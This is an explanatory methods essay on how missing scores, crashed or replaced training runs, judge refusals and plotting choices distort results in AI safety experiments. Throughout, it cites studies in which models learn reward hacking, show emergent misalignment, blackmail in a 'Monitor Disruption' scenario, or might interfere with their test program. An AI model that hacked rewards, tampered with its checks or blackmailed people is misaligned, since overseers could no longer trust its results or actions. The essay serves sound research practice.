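Most experiments end with fewer scores than the researchers planned. Training runs crash, agents run out of time, and judge models refuse to grade transcripts or give grades that a program can't read. If scores go missing for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study, researchers can ignore them and lose only some precision. But if the worst transcripts are the most likely to go ungraded, how researchers handle missing scores can create a difference between conditions or hide one.

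### Where scores go missing

A training run can diverge, meaning the model's weights change so sharply that it stops producing anything useful. A run can also stop because a machine fails or the job reaches its time limit. During evaluation, an agent can time out, or a model can reach its length limit before giving an answer. The judge can then refuse to grade a transcript or respond in the wrong format.

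The share of results lost varies widely between studies. An analysis of agent failures in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excludes about 27% of trials because of problems such as crashed test environments and interruptions from model providers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, required the judge to give verdicts in a fixed format, and almost all of its 486,620 grading calls returned a readable verdict.

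A program can also misread a grade without reporting any error. In a pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that give in when a user disagrees, the program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every wrong answer as right, and a small model appeared to have 100% accuracy. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading.

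### Three kinds of missing data

Scores are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the transcript or its score. This happens, for example, if a judge grades transcripts in random order and a power cut destroys the grades of those it was processing. Dropping the missing scores then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Scores are missing at random given what is observed if the chance that a score is missing depends on something the researchers recorded, but not on the score itself once they account for that. Suppose a judge often fails on long transcripts, but among transcripts of the same length it fails equally often on misaligned ones and others. A condition has 50 short and 50 long transcripts. The judge grades all the short ones and flags 2 as misaligned, but grades only 25 of the long ones and flags 5. Dropping the ungraded transcripts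 gives a rate of 7 out of 75, or 9.3%. Since half the transcripts are long, a better estimate is the average of the 4% rate for short transcripts and the 20% rate for long ones, which is 12%.

Scores are missing not at random if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after researchers account for everything they recorded. This would happen if a judge refused to grade the most harmful transcripts. Researchers then can't rely on reweighting the graded transcripts to fix the estimate, because the ungraded ones are worse in ways the records don't capture.

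Researchers can't tell from the graded transcripts alone whether the ungraded ones are worse. To find out, they need to grade some of those another way, such as by hand.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checked how often five judges failed to score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The judge Gemma-4-31B-it left out only 1.6% of its scores, but 10.4% of the coach's responses lacked at least one score from it. The missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts and in two of the seven measures, correctness and completeness, so they were not missing completely at random. They could still be missing at random given what is observed, if prompt length and measure fully explain the gaps.

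DeShong and colleagues ran the local judges with no randomness in word choice, so asking a judge again left the same responses unscored. They therefore compared the judges only on responses that all five had scored. For correctness, this left 378 of 400 responses in their main comparison. They acknowledge that the results describe only responses that every judge could score.

### What the fallback rules do

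Each fallback rule makes an assumption about the missing scores.

| Fallback | When it is reasonable | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the missing score | The loss is unrelated to the behaviour | Understates misbehaviour if bad transcripts are more likely to go missing |
| Count it as a failure | The model caused the problem, for example by running out of time | Understates ability if faulty equipment caused the problem |
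| Count it as zero | Zero really is the likely score | Understates misbehaviour if zero means "safe" |
| Keep the score of the last checkpoint | The behaviour had already levelled off | Misses behaviour that would have appeared later in training |
| Replace the run with a new seed | An outside fault stopped the run | Hides unstable training if the method caused the crash |
| Give a default grade | Very few grades are missing | Pulls a condition towards the default, especially if many of its grades are missing |

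*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) measures the effect of the fallback, the rule for unreadable answers, on tests that combine images and text. With the models' outputs held fixed, changing this rule moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on one benchmark. On an easy benchmark where nearly every answer followed the format, it moved accuracy by only about 1 point.

Replacing failed gradings with a default grade can create a difference between two equally good conditions. Suppose the true average is 8 out of 10 in both, but the judge fails to grade 10% of transcripts in one condition and 30% in the other. If each missing grade is recorded as 5, the averages are 7.7 and 7.1.

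Using a crashed run's last checkpoint score can hide a behaviour that appears late in training. In *Steering RL Training*, models without a safeguard usually learned to hack within 80 to 100 steps. If one of those runs had crashed at step 60, it would have counted as a run that never hacked.

#### Failures and timeouts

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 146 problems in biological data analysis, with three attempts at each. It counted crashes, timeouts and attempts missing from the records as failures. This rule affected models unequally, because all 119 attempts that hit the 100-step limit came from two Grok models. Dropping those attempts would have raised the two models' combined accuracy from 24% to 27%, about the same as GPT-5.1's.

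Counting these attempts as failures seems right, because the Grok models wasted many of their steps on formatting errors. The same rule is harder to defend when a server crashes, since it penalizes whichever model was running.

A timeout isn't always a failure either. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the graders checked the state each agent had left when its time ran out, and 11.8% of these attempts passed, so counting every timeout as a failure would have misgraded them.

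Listing errors separately for each condition lets readers work out how much they matter. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) does this when comparing an agent system called SPELL with OpenAI's Codex. The same five test items timed out for both systems, so they couldn't affect the difference between them. SPELL also had one to three agent timeouts of its own at each effort level.

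#### Answers that are too long

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes mathematics solutions that reached the length limit before giving a final answer. In one dataset, 31.2% of the remaining solutions were wrong. Counting the unfinished solutions as wrong would raise this to 37.1%, which is how often the model failed to give a correct answer within the limit.

A longer limit can show whether the model only needed more space. In this case, 37% of the unfinished problems were still unfinished at three times the original limit, so many of the solutions would probably never have ended. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) compared five Portuguese-language models and found that up to 32% of answers hit a limit of 512 tokens, or word pieces. They doubled the limit and generated every model's answers again. Rerunning with a longer limit is better than any fallback because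 it recovers missing answers, and giving all five models the new limit kept the comparison fair.

Some researchers generate several answers and keep one that a program can read. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the first correctly formatted answer out of five. If a model's badly formatted answers tend to contain worse reasoning, this selection will make the model look better than it usually is.

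### Worst-case bounds

Suppose researchers collect 100 transcripts in each of two conditions. In condition A, the judge grades 90 and flags 9 as misaligned. In condition B, it grades 70 and flags 7. The result depends on what the researchers assume about the 10 ungraded transcripts in A and the 30 in B.

| Rule for missing grades | A | B | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
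| Count them as safe | 9% | 7% | −2 points |
| Count them as unsafe | 19% | 37% | +18 points |

The two conditions could look equally safe, or B could look slightly safer or much more dangerous, all from the same 160 grades.

Researchers can report worst-case bounds instead of choosing a rule for missing grades. If a condition has n transcripts, of which f are flagged as unsafe and m have no grade, its unsafe rate is between f/n and (f + m)/n. A's rate is between 9% and 19%, and B's is between 7% and 37%. The difference, B − A, is lowest if all of B's ungraded transcripts are safe and all of A's are unsafe, which gives 7 − 19 = −12 points. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 37 − 9 = +28 points.

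The range is 40 points wide because 10% of A's grades and 30% of B's are missing. Collecting more transcripts won't narrow the range if the same shares are missing. The range also covers only these 200 transcripts, so it doesn't include the added uncertainty about new transcripts and new training runs.

The extremes are often unrealistic, so it is useful to ask what would change the conclusion. If the same share r of the missing transcripts is unsafe in both conditions, A's rate is 9 + 10r and B's is 7 + 30r, in percentage points. The two rates are equal when r is 10%. B is worse if r is higher than that, which is quite possible if the judge tends to refuse harmful material.

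The researchers could settle this by grading the 40 missing transcripts by hand. If they found 1 unsafe transcript in A and 12 in B, the rates would be 10% and 19%. Grading a random sample of the missing transcripts would also narrow the range considerably.

Bounds on a result can show that missing data hardly affect it. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests whether prepared instructions, called skills, help agents complete tasks. Agents solved 31.3% of tasks without skills and 47.7% with them. Attempts without a score count as zero, but they made up only 0.6% of attempts without skills and 1.0% of attempts with them. However these attempts had been scored, the gap in solved tasks would be between 15.8 and 17.4 percentage points.

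In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, missing grades leave a lot of uncertainty about the judge's error rate. The judge's output was unreadable for 30 of 210 responses, and the error rate on the rest was 4.72%. Counting all 30 as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%, which the paper reports as an upper bound.

### When the judge refuses

Safety evaluations are especially vulnerable to judge refusals, because the transcripts researchers most want to grade may contain material that the judge's safety training leads it to avoid.

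Menezes and colleagues used Claude to grade answers to six safety questions in a broader test. Claude refused to score two of the questions for every model, whatever the model had answered. The program averaged the remaining scores without any warning, so the safety category shrank from six questions to four. The same problem had gone unnoticed in eight earlier reports from the project.

The judge refused to grade the same two questions for every model, so the comparison on the other four was still fair, but it didn't measure how the models handled those two. The two best models averaged 9.75 and 9.00 out of 10 on the four graded questions. Since the lowest possible score is 1, their averages over all six could be anywhere from 6.8 to 9.8 and from 6.3 to 9.3, so the test can't show which model did better. The project's main safety result isn't affected, because it comes from a separate set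 of 218 questions. Menezes and colleagues now report the number of graded questions beside each average and count the judge's refusals.

Refusals also differ between judges. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none of them. Rewording the prompt could also change whether a judge answered. In a safety experiment, an intervention can change how a model writes, and so which transcripts the judge refuses. If researchers compare only the graded transcripts, they may be comparing different kinds of transcripts in the two conditions. They should therefore report the refusal rate as a separate result.

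#### Checking whether exclusions matter

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) studies whether irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked an answer, change a judge's scores. It excludes unreadable scores, which made up 0.9–2.6% of the total for each of seven judges, and argues that this is unlikely to bias the results because the failures were similar with and without the cues.

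They also calculated that outputs that hit the length limit could shift the average effects by less than 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That figure looks too small for Llama-3.1-8B, which hit the limit in 0.8% of cases and gave an average score of 5.7. If each of those cases should have received the lowest score instead of an average one, the mean would change by about 0.04 points. The calculation also leaves out most of the unreadable scores, which usually had other causes.

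The main finding holds even under much harsher assumptions about missing scores. Negative cues lowered Llama's average score by 0.85 points. If 2.6% of scores were missing in each condition, and every missing score was 10 with negative cues and 1 without them, the cues would still lower the average by about 0.6 points.

### Crashed and replaced runs

Losing a run is much more serious than losing a transcript. If one of five runs has no misalignment rate, the condition's mean could be anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, even if the judge graded every transcript from the other four.

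Patterson and colleagues list discarding or replacing runs among the common errors in reinforcement learning experiments. They point out that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly, but those researchers have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have no comparable reason to exclude a bad run. When Patterson and colleagues tested the DQN algorithm, a few agents learned to jump off a simulated cliff at every opportunity. Removing those agents would have hidden a real weakness of the algorithm.

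Replacing failed runs can hide that a safeguard makes training less stable. Suppose 10% of runs diverge without the safeguard and 30% diverge with it, but the models that finish training are equally capable. If the team replaces every diverged run with a new seed, the safeguard will appear to have no downside. The team could avoid this by reporting how many runs it started in each condition and how many of them diverged.

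Replacing a run is easier to justify when the cause of the failure clearly lies outside the experiment, such as a power cut. Even then, using the same seed may not reproduce the lost run. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measures how often models trained with reinforcement learning disclose their failures. The researchers kept the seed and total batch size fixed but changed how the computer split each batch into smaller parts. The split should make no difference in exact arithmetic, but the disclosure rate ranged from 19% to 85% across six set-ups, while the share of problems solved ranged only from 33% to 46%. Five exact repeats of one set-up gave identical results.

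A team that restarts a crashed run on different hardware may get a very different model. This causes no bias if the crash was unrelated to the model's behaviour. But if researchers are more willing to blame the hardware when a run looks bad, they will replace bad runs more often than good ones.

*StructRL* (2026) shows how to limit this discretion. Before each set of runs, the researchers recorded the tasks, seeds and decision rules in a file. They stored a checksum, a short code that would reveal any later edit, and marked the changes they did make. In one study, they could use the computers for only 90 minutes at a time, so they resumed each interrupted run instead of starting a new one. They reported all 38 planned runs.

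#### Time limits that hide bad runs

A time limit can make failures look milder without removing any run. In MountainCar, the hill-climbing task from *RLDiscover*, an agent loses a point for every step. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per attempt. With the shorter limits, average performance looked better and the runs looked more alike, because an agent that might have stayed stuck for thousands of steps could lose only a few hundred points. Such a limit is probably also why every failed run in *RLDiscover* scored exactly −200.

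#### Curves that change when a run ends

Suppose three runs have hack rates of 0, 0 and 60% at step 100, so their mean is 20%. The third run then crashes. If the plotting program averages only the remaining runs, the mean falls to 0% at the next step. It looks as if training has removed the hacking, although none of the models has changed. In a plot of task performance, losing the worst run would make the mean rise.

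The average is more likely to mislead if the bad behaviour itself can end a run. For example, a model that learns to interfere with its test program could plausibly also crash the training job. Researchers can avoid a false drop in the average by ending it at the last step all runs reached, while still showing the individual runs in full.

### Choosing runs by their results

Sometimes researchers have every score but average only some of the runs. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning papers often reported only the best few of several runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs score on average about 0.74 standard deviations above the method's true mean.

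Averaging only the runs that learned to hack is a less obvious form of selection in safety research, and it can reverse the apparent effect of a safeguard. Suppose a team does ten runs without a safeguard. Two never hack and have a misalignment rate of 0%. The other eight learn to hack, six with a rate of 20% and two with a rate of 60%. The mean is 24% over all ten runs and 30% over the eight that hacked.

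Now suppose a safeguard stops the six milder runs from hacking, which lowers their misalignment rate to 0%, and leaves the other four unchanged. The mean over all ten runs falls to 12%. But only the two worst runs still hack, so the mean among hacking runs rises from 30% to 60%, which makes the safeguard appear to double misalignment even though it made no run worse.

Comparing only the runs that learned to hack can bias the result, because the safeguard affects which runs those are. Seed differences don't systematically favor either condition when all the runs are compared, but the hacking runs with the safeguard may differ from those without it in ways that the safeguard did not cause. Statisticians call this kind of comparison conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Comparing only the transcripts that a judge agreed to grade causes bias for the same reason.

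Researchers should report how many runs hacked in each condition as well as the average over all runs. In the example, the safeguard reduced the number of hacking runs from eight to two and halved the average misalignment rate.

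## What can a figure show or hide?

Several common ways of plotting results mislead readers when each bar or curve represents only three to five runs, even if the underlying numbers are correct. For the same three runs, one formula can produce an error bar more than four times as long as another formula does.

### Error bars

With only three runs, an error bar showing one standard error on each side contains the true mean just 58% of the time, as Motulsky (2014) notes in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, compared with 68% for large samples. Readers tend to assume that the chance is higher.

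The table compares common error bars for scores that follow a bell curve. It gives lengths in standard deviations, calculated from the runs themselves.

| What the error bar shows | Length on each side, three runs | How often it contains the true mean, three runs | Same, five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard error | 0.58 | 58% | 63% |
| Lowest run to highest run | 0.87 to 1 (half the range) | 75% | 94% |
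| One standard deviation | 1 | 77% | 91% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 1.13 | 81% | 88% |
| True 95% confidence interval | 2.48 | 95% | 95% |

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only when researchers already know how much runs vary. The correct multiplier for three runs is 4.30.

An unlabelled error bar could be any of these. If a bar extends 5 points on each side of a three-run mean, the 95% interval extends 5 points if the bar already shows it, 11 if the bar shows 1.96 standard errors, 12 if it shows a standard deviation and 22 if it shows a standard error. (If the researchers pooled transcripts, the bar may say almost nothing about variation between runs.)

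The number of runs also affects how steady a condition looks when error bars show standard errors. If two conditions both have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 11.5 points with three runs and 5.8 with twelve. A reader could wrongly conclude that training is more consistent in the condition with twelve runs. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, warn that plotting standard errors instead of standard deviations makes differences between groups look larger, especially when the groups differ in size.

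A band shaded from the lowest run to the highest tends to widen as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, its average width is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 4.1 with 30, so a method will look noisier when a team does more runs.

Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting standard errors. They recommend a confidence interval to show uncertainty about the mean, and a tolerance interval to show how much individual runs vary. A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain a stated share of future runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, a tolerance interval covering 90% of runs with 95% confidence requires at least 46 runs, so most safety experiments would do better to show the individual runs.

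### Overlapping intervals

When two error bars overlap, readers often conclude that the conditions don't differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

It is a mistake to call a difference significant only if the two error bars don't overlap, because this test adds the lengths of the bars. Independent errors partly cancel, so if both bars have the same length, the error bar for the difference is only √2, or about 1.41, times as long as either, rather than twice as long. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists got this wrong.

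With three runs per condition, the two rules differ even more. If one condition has hack rates of 10, 12 and 14% and another has 18, 20 and 22%, their 95% intervals are 7 to 17% and 15 to 25%, which overlap. But the difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 12.5, and a t-test gives p = 0.008. That p-value depends on the scores being roughly normally distributed. A two-sided permutation test doesn't require this, but with this few runs its p-value can't be below 0.10.

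The opposite mistake is to treat a gap between standard-error bars as proof of a difference. If two conditions are identical and each has three runs with normally distributed results, their standard-error bars won't overlap about 25% of the time. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, a psychology paper, gives a rule of thumb that two means differ significantly if they are about three standard errors apart, but this rule is for groups of at least ten measurements. For two groups of three, the means have to be about four standard errors apart to differ significantly.

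Researchers can avoid both mistakes by plotting the difference with its own interval. Patterson and colleagues do this for two algorithms on the hill-climbing task MountainCar. The separate learning curves look nearly the same early in training, but a curve of the differences makes it much easier to judge whether one algorithm is ahead.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two methods are equal. On the Atari 100k games, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference between the algorithms SPR and DER with 5 to 15 runs, but found one with more runs.

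### Curves that look gradual

In this example, the hack rates of three runs jump from 0 to 0.9, one at step 80, one at step 120 and one at step 160. The last column of the table smooths the average by replacing each value with the mean over the previous 40 steps.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Smoothed average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
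| 140 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 220 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average hack rate rises in three jumps, and smoothing turns them into a straight line from step 80 to step 200, which makes it look as if the models slowly learned to hack. None of these models ever had a hack rate of 30%, but a reader might conclude from the line that a developer could check the model occasionally and stop training when it reached that rate.

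Smoothing also changes when things seem to happen. In the example, the smoothed curve peaks 40 steps late. If each point instead averaged the 20 steps on either side, the curve would start to rise 20 steps before any model hacked. This matters when researchers want to know whether hacking comes before broader misalignment. If they smooth the hack rate over past steps but plot misalignment unsmoothed, misalignment could appear to come first even if the two began together.

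The slope of an average curve depends partly on how similar the runs are in their timing. If all three runs had jumped at step 120, the average would have jumped too, even though no single run would have learned more abruptly. Jose and Stastny report that their document-trained models learned to hack faster and more reliably than ordinary ones, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. An average curve can't show how much of such a difference comes from runs learning earlier and how much comes from them learning at more similar times.

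Their hack-rate curves also include only the runs that learned to hack, as the caption explains. A reader who misses the caption could wrongly conclude that every ordinary run ended with a hack rate near 100%.

Plotting each run as a thin line solves most of these problems. With many runs, researchers can also list the step at which each one first passed a hack rate of 50%. Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the run with the median overall performance. When they did this for the DQN algorithm, the median run fluctuated much more than the average curve, because averaging had smoothed out the instability of individual agents.

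### The best checkpoint

A bar can show each run's final checkpoint or its best one, and readers usually can't tell which from the bar. The choice can greatly affect the scores. When Agarwal and colleagues rescored DER, an Atari algorithm, using the selective rules behind CURL's and SUNRISE's published results, its scores changed by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

Choosing which checkpoints to report could make a useless safeguard look effective. If a model's true hack rate is 20% at each of ten checkpoints, with or without the safeguard, and researchers score 100 transcripts per checkpoint, the highest measured rate will be about 26% on average and the lowest about 14%. A team that reported the highest rate without the safeguard and the lowest rate with it would find an improvement of about 12 points from noise alone.

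A developer can avoid this bias by using one set of transcripts to choose which checkpoint to release and another to measure its hacking rate. In the example, the checkpoint that seemed to hack 14% of the time would hack about 20% of the time in new transcripts.

### The best seeds

Patterson and colleagues ran soft actor-critic (SAC) 30 times to try to reproduce published learning curves. The original figure shows the average of five runs, with shading from the lowest to the highest. When they followed the published description, they got a lower average and a wider band.

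They then found an option in the original code that the paper had not mentioned, which makes the agent take random actions for the first 10,000 steps. With this option, the average closely matched the published one, but the band was still wider. Finally, they kept only the best five of their 30 runs, and both the average and the band came much closer to the original figure.

This does not show that the original team selected its seeds. An earlier study found code for choosing the best seeds in a related program, and that code was compatible with SAC's. But a band from five unselected runs would also be narrower than one from 30. For normally distributed scores, the average width would be 2.3 standard deviations instead of 4.1. A fairer check would draw many random groups of five from the 30 runs and count how often their bands are as narrow as the published one.

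Showing only the best seeds makes a method look better and more reliable than it is. The best five of 30 runs score on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The gap between the highest and lowest of those five is only about 1 standard deviation, less than half the gap expected among five runs chosen at random.

### Showing one striking run

A figure of a single run can be useful, for example to show how a model moved from honest solutions to hacking. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which explain how an algorithm behaves. They consider both valuable but warn against confusing them.

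Their own paper is a good example of how to present one run. It begins with the learning curve of a single agent in a maze, points out that this agent may have been lucky, and then shows the curves of 30 agents. In a safety paper, the caption should state how many runs there were and why the researchers chose the one shown. For example, "the only one of ten runs that learned to hack" gives readers a very different impression from "an example run".

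### Bars and cut axes

Readers compare bars by height, so cutting off the bottom of the axis exaggerates the difference between them. If two misalignment scores are 0.32 and 0.36 and the axis starts at 0.30, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although its score is only one-eighth higher. A full axis, however, can hide a difference. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenfold rise in the blackmail rate, from 0.1% to 1%, is almost invisible.

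A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, would make this rise visible. But such an axis cannot show zero, so plotting software may drop the runs with no blackmail, leaving only those where it occurred.

Even with an honest axis, a bar can stand for very different results. These three sets of hack rates all have a mean of 30% and a standard error of 15 points:

- 15, 15 and 60%
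- 4, 30 and 56%
- 0, 45 and 45%

A bar chart with error bars would look the same for all three sets of runs. In the first set, one run hacks much more than the others. In the second, the runs are evenly spread, and in the third, one run never hacks. Each set would call for a different follow-up experiment.

Bar graphs of continuous data are very common in other fields. Weissgerber and colleagues reviewed 703 physiology papers and found that 86% had at least one, while only 13% had a plot of individual values. In three-quarters of the papers, the smallest group in a figure had between two and six observations.

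### Composite scores

A bar can also combine several tests, and one of them may account for most of the difference between bars. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, document training alone raised the score on the blackmail test, Monitor Disruption, from about 0 to about 0.9. The average of the other nine measures rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. Monitor Disruption therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the initial increase in the combined score.

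A reader who saw only the combined score could conclude that document training had made the model much worse in general. Jose and Stastny prevent this by plotting all ten measures separately and repeating the main figure without Monitor Disruption, a blackmail scenario. They note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic.

The nine remaining measures also give a clearer picture of what reinforcement learning did.

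| Training | Ordinary model | Document-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 |
| After training in the repaired environment | not listed | 0.334 |

Learning to hack raised the average score by 0.134 in the document-trained model and by 0.033 in the ordinary one. But the document-trained model's score also rose by 0.036 in the repaired environment, where it could not hack, so hacking may not explain all of the 0.134. The ordinary model's small increase suggests its emergent misalignment was mild outside the blackmail scenario.

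Averages over games can have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two algorithms scored more than 50 times human level on one Atari game, James Bond. That game alone adds at least 0.9 to their averages over 55 games, where 1 is human level. The median avoids this but can hide failures, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median.

### Plotting every run

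The run-level figure in Jose and Stastny's appendix has a dot for each run, so readers can see how many runs each bar represents and whether a high average comes from one unusual run. Dashed lines mark the models before reinforcement learning because there is only one of each, which lets readers know that those scores don't measure variation between training runs.

Dots at the same height need a small sideways shift, or five runs with no hacking will look like one. Researchers also have to decide what each dot represents. For example, a plot of the 113 per-problem averages in *Steering RL Training* would seem to contain plenty of data but wouldn't show how much the three training runs differed.

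Cell biologists can show variation between repeated experiments in a SuperPlot, as *Practical considerations for data exploration in quantitative cell biology* recommends. *Mechanical forces stimulate Golgi export*, a study of how cells move proteins, uses small pale dots for individual cells and large outlined dots for the mean of each repeat. Colours show which cells belong to which repeat, and the error bars use only the repeat means. A safety paper could use small dots for a model's average score on each evaluation prompt and large dots for its runs.

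The small dots can show variation that run averages hide. In *Let's Play Again*, one algorithm's scores on the Atari game Q\*bert formed two clusters within individual trained models. The mean score was 2,425, with a standard error of 54, but scores near the mean were among the rarest. A figure with one dot per model would have shown only the ten models' averages, which hide both clusters.

Readers can't tell from the dots whether the researchers left out any runs, or whether a dot shows a run's best checkpoint or its final one. To find out, they need the caption and a file of every run's scores at every checkpoint.

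## How far can defensible choices move a single result?

In the invented experiment below, a safeguard lowers the hacking rate by 0.08 to 0.70, depending on how the researchers summarize the same eight runs. Each summary is a defensible answer to some question, but readers may take it as the answer to a different one.

### Eight invented runs

A team trains three models without a safeguard (the control) and five with one (the intervention), then measures how often each model hacks.

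| Condition | Final hacking rates |
| --- | --- |
| Control | 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 |
| Intervention | 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.00, and a crashed run with 0.60 at its last checkpoint |

The next table gives the control's result minus the intervention's, so a larger number makes the safeguard look better.

| Summary of each group | Crashed run dropped | Crashed run scored as 0 | Last checkpoint carried forward |
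| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Median | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Worst run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of runs above 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The choice of summary matters much more here than the rule for the crashed run. The medians are far apart because the middle control run hacks and the middle intervention run doesn't. This gap depends on a single run. If the control run with a rate of 0.75 had ended at 0.10 instead, the medians would differ by only about 0.03 when the crashed run is dropped.

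These summaries are useful for different safety questions. The mean estimates how much hacking to expect from a model trained this way, while the median describes a typical run and can miss rare but severe hacking. The share of runs above 0.5 estimates how often training produces substantial hacking. Any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.60 would give the same counts here.

The worst run matters if one bad model could do serious harm, but comparing worst runs is unfair here because the intervention had more runs. The mean of the runs above 0.5 measures how severe hacking is once a model has learned it, not the safeguard's overall effect.

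The best rule for scoring the crashed run also depends on the question. Scoring it as zero makes sense for estimating how much hacking reaches users, since nobody would deploy a crashed model. It makes little sense for judging whether the safeguard stops models from learning to hack, because this model had already learned to, so carrying its last score forward is better. If the crashed run's final rate could have been anything from 0 to 1, the gap in means is between 0.18 and 0.38.

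None of these choices makes the evidence strong. With the crashed run dropped, there are 35 ways to assign the condition labels to the seven remaining runs, and 7 of them give a gap in means at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so the exact two-sided permutation test gives p = 0.20. Scoring the crashed run as zero gives p = 0.21, and carrying its last score forward gives p = 0.20. A test on the medians, with the crashed run dropped, gives p = 0.14.

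### Why running only one analysis doesn't solve the problem

Suppose the team reports only the medians and truthfully says that it ran no other analysis. Its p-value can still be misleading if it chose the median after looking at the scores. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of arriving at a test:

- There is only one possible test, and the researchers run it.
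- The researchers choose one of several possible tests before seeing the data.
- They run one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
- They run many tests and report the best result.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers in published psychology often run a single analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. Researchers hear this criticism as an accusation that they tried many analyses and reported the best, and reply that they ran only one. But a p-value describes how often results at least this extreme would occur in repeated experiments with no real effect. To calculate it correctly, we need to know which analysis the researchers would have run in each of those experiments.

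For example, suppose a safeguard has no effect on either hacking in code or flattery in chat, and chance differences in the two measures are independent and equally large. A team charts both measures and tests only the one with the larger gap. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but the team will find a significant difference whenever either test would have found one, so its actual rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With five such measures, it would be about 23%.

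Different summaries of the same scores tend to agree, so choosing between them has a smaller effect. In the invented experiment, a test on the means gives a p-value of 0.20 or less for 7 of the 35 possible assignments of labels. A test on the medians also does so for 7, and 5 of these are the same. A team that used whichever test gave the lower p-value would get 0.20 or less for 9 of the 35, or 26% of the time instead of 20%.

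Several choices together can distort a result much more. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations to show that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases false positives. With that flexibility, a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist is, in many cases, more likely to find evidence for it than not.

A researcher can make this kind of choice without looking for significance. Rubin describes a researcher who sees that scores are skewed and takes their logarithm to make them suit a t-test. The reason is sensible, but the decision depends on the data, and Rubin argues that this raises the chance of a false positive. A safety team might switch to the median when a break-out run appears in the intervention group, but keep the mean when one appears in the control group. The team could justify the median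 as a way to limit the effect of outliers and the mean as a way to count rare failures, but both choices would favor the safeguard.

The same problem affects decisions made before any test, such as what to do with a crashed run. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman sees little difference between choices in processing data and choices in analysing it. Gelman and Loken give the example of a study whose central finding was that the link between men's arm size and political attitudes was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this difference became significant only after the researchers removed two survey questions that seemed unreliable there. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but point out that the decisions depend on the data.

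They also note that this would not be a major problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. If all thirty control runs showed heavy hacking and a safeguard eliminated it in thirty others, the safeguard would look effective under almost any reasonable analysis. Experiments with three to five runs per condition and variable results are much more vulnerable.

### Running all the reasonable analyses

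Researchers can also run every reasonable analysis and show all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) call this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing transparency*. They list the defensible options at each step of data processing, create a data set for every consistent combination, and run the same test on each.

Steegen et al. reanalyzed a study that reported a link between fertility and religiosity, which ran in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original team had made several debatable choices, including which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took most of their alternative choices from that team's other papers. Combining the choices gave 120 data sets, of which only 7 produced a significant result.

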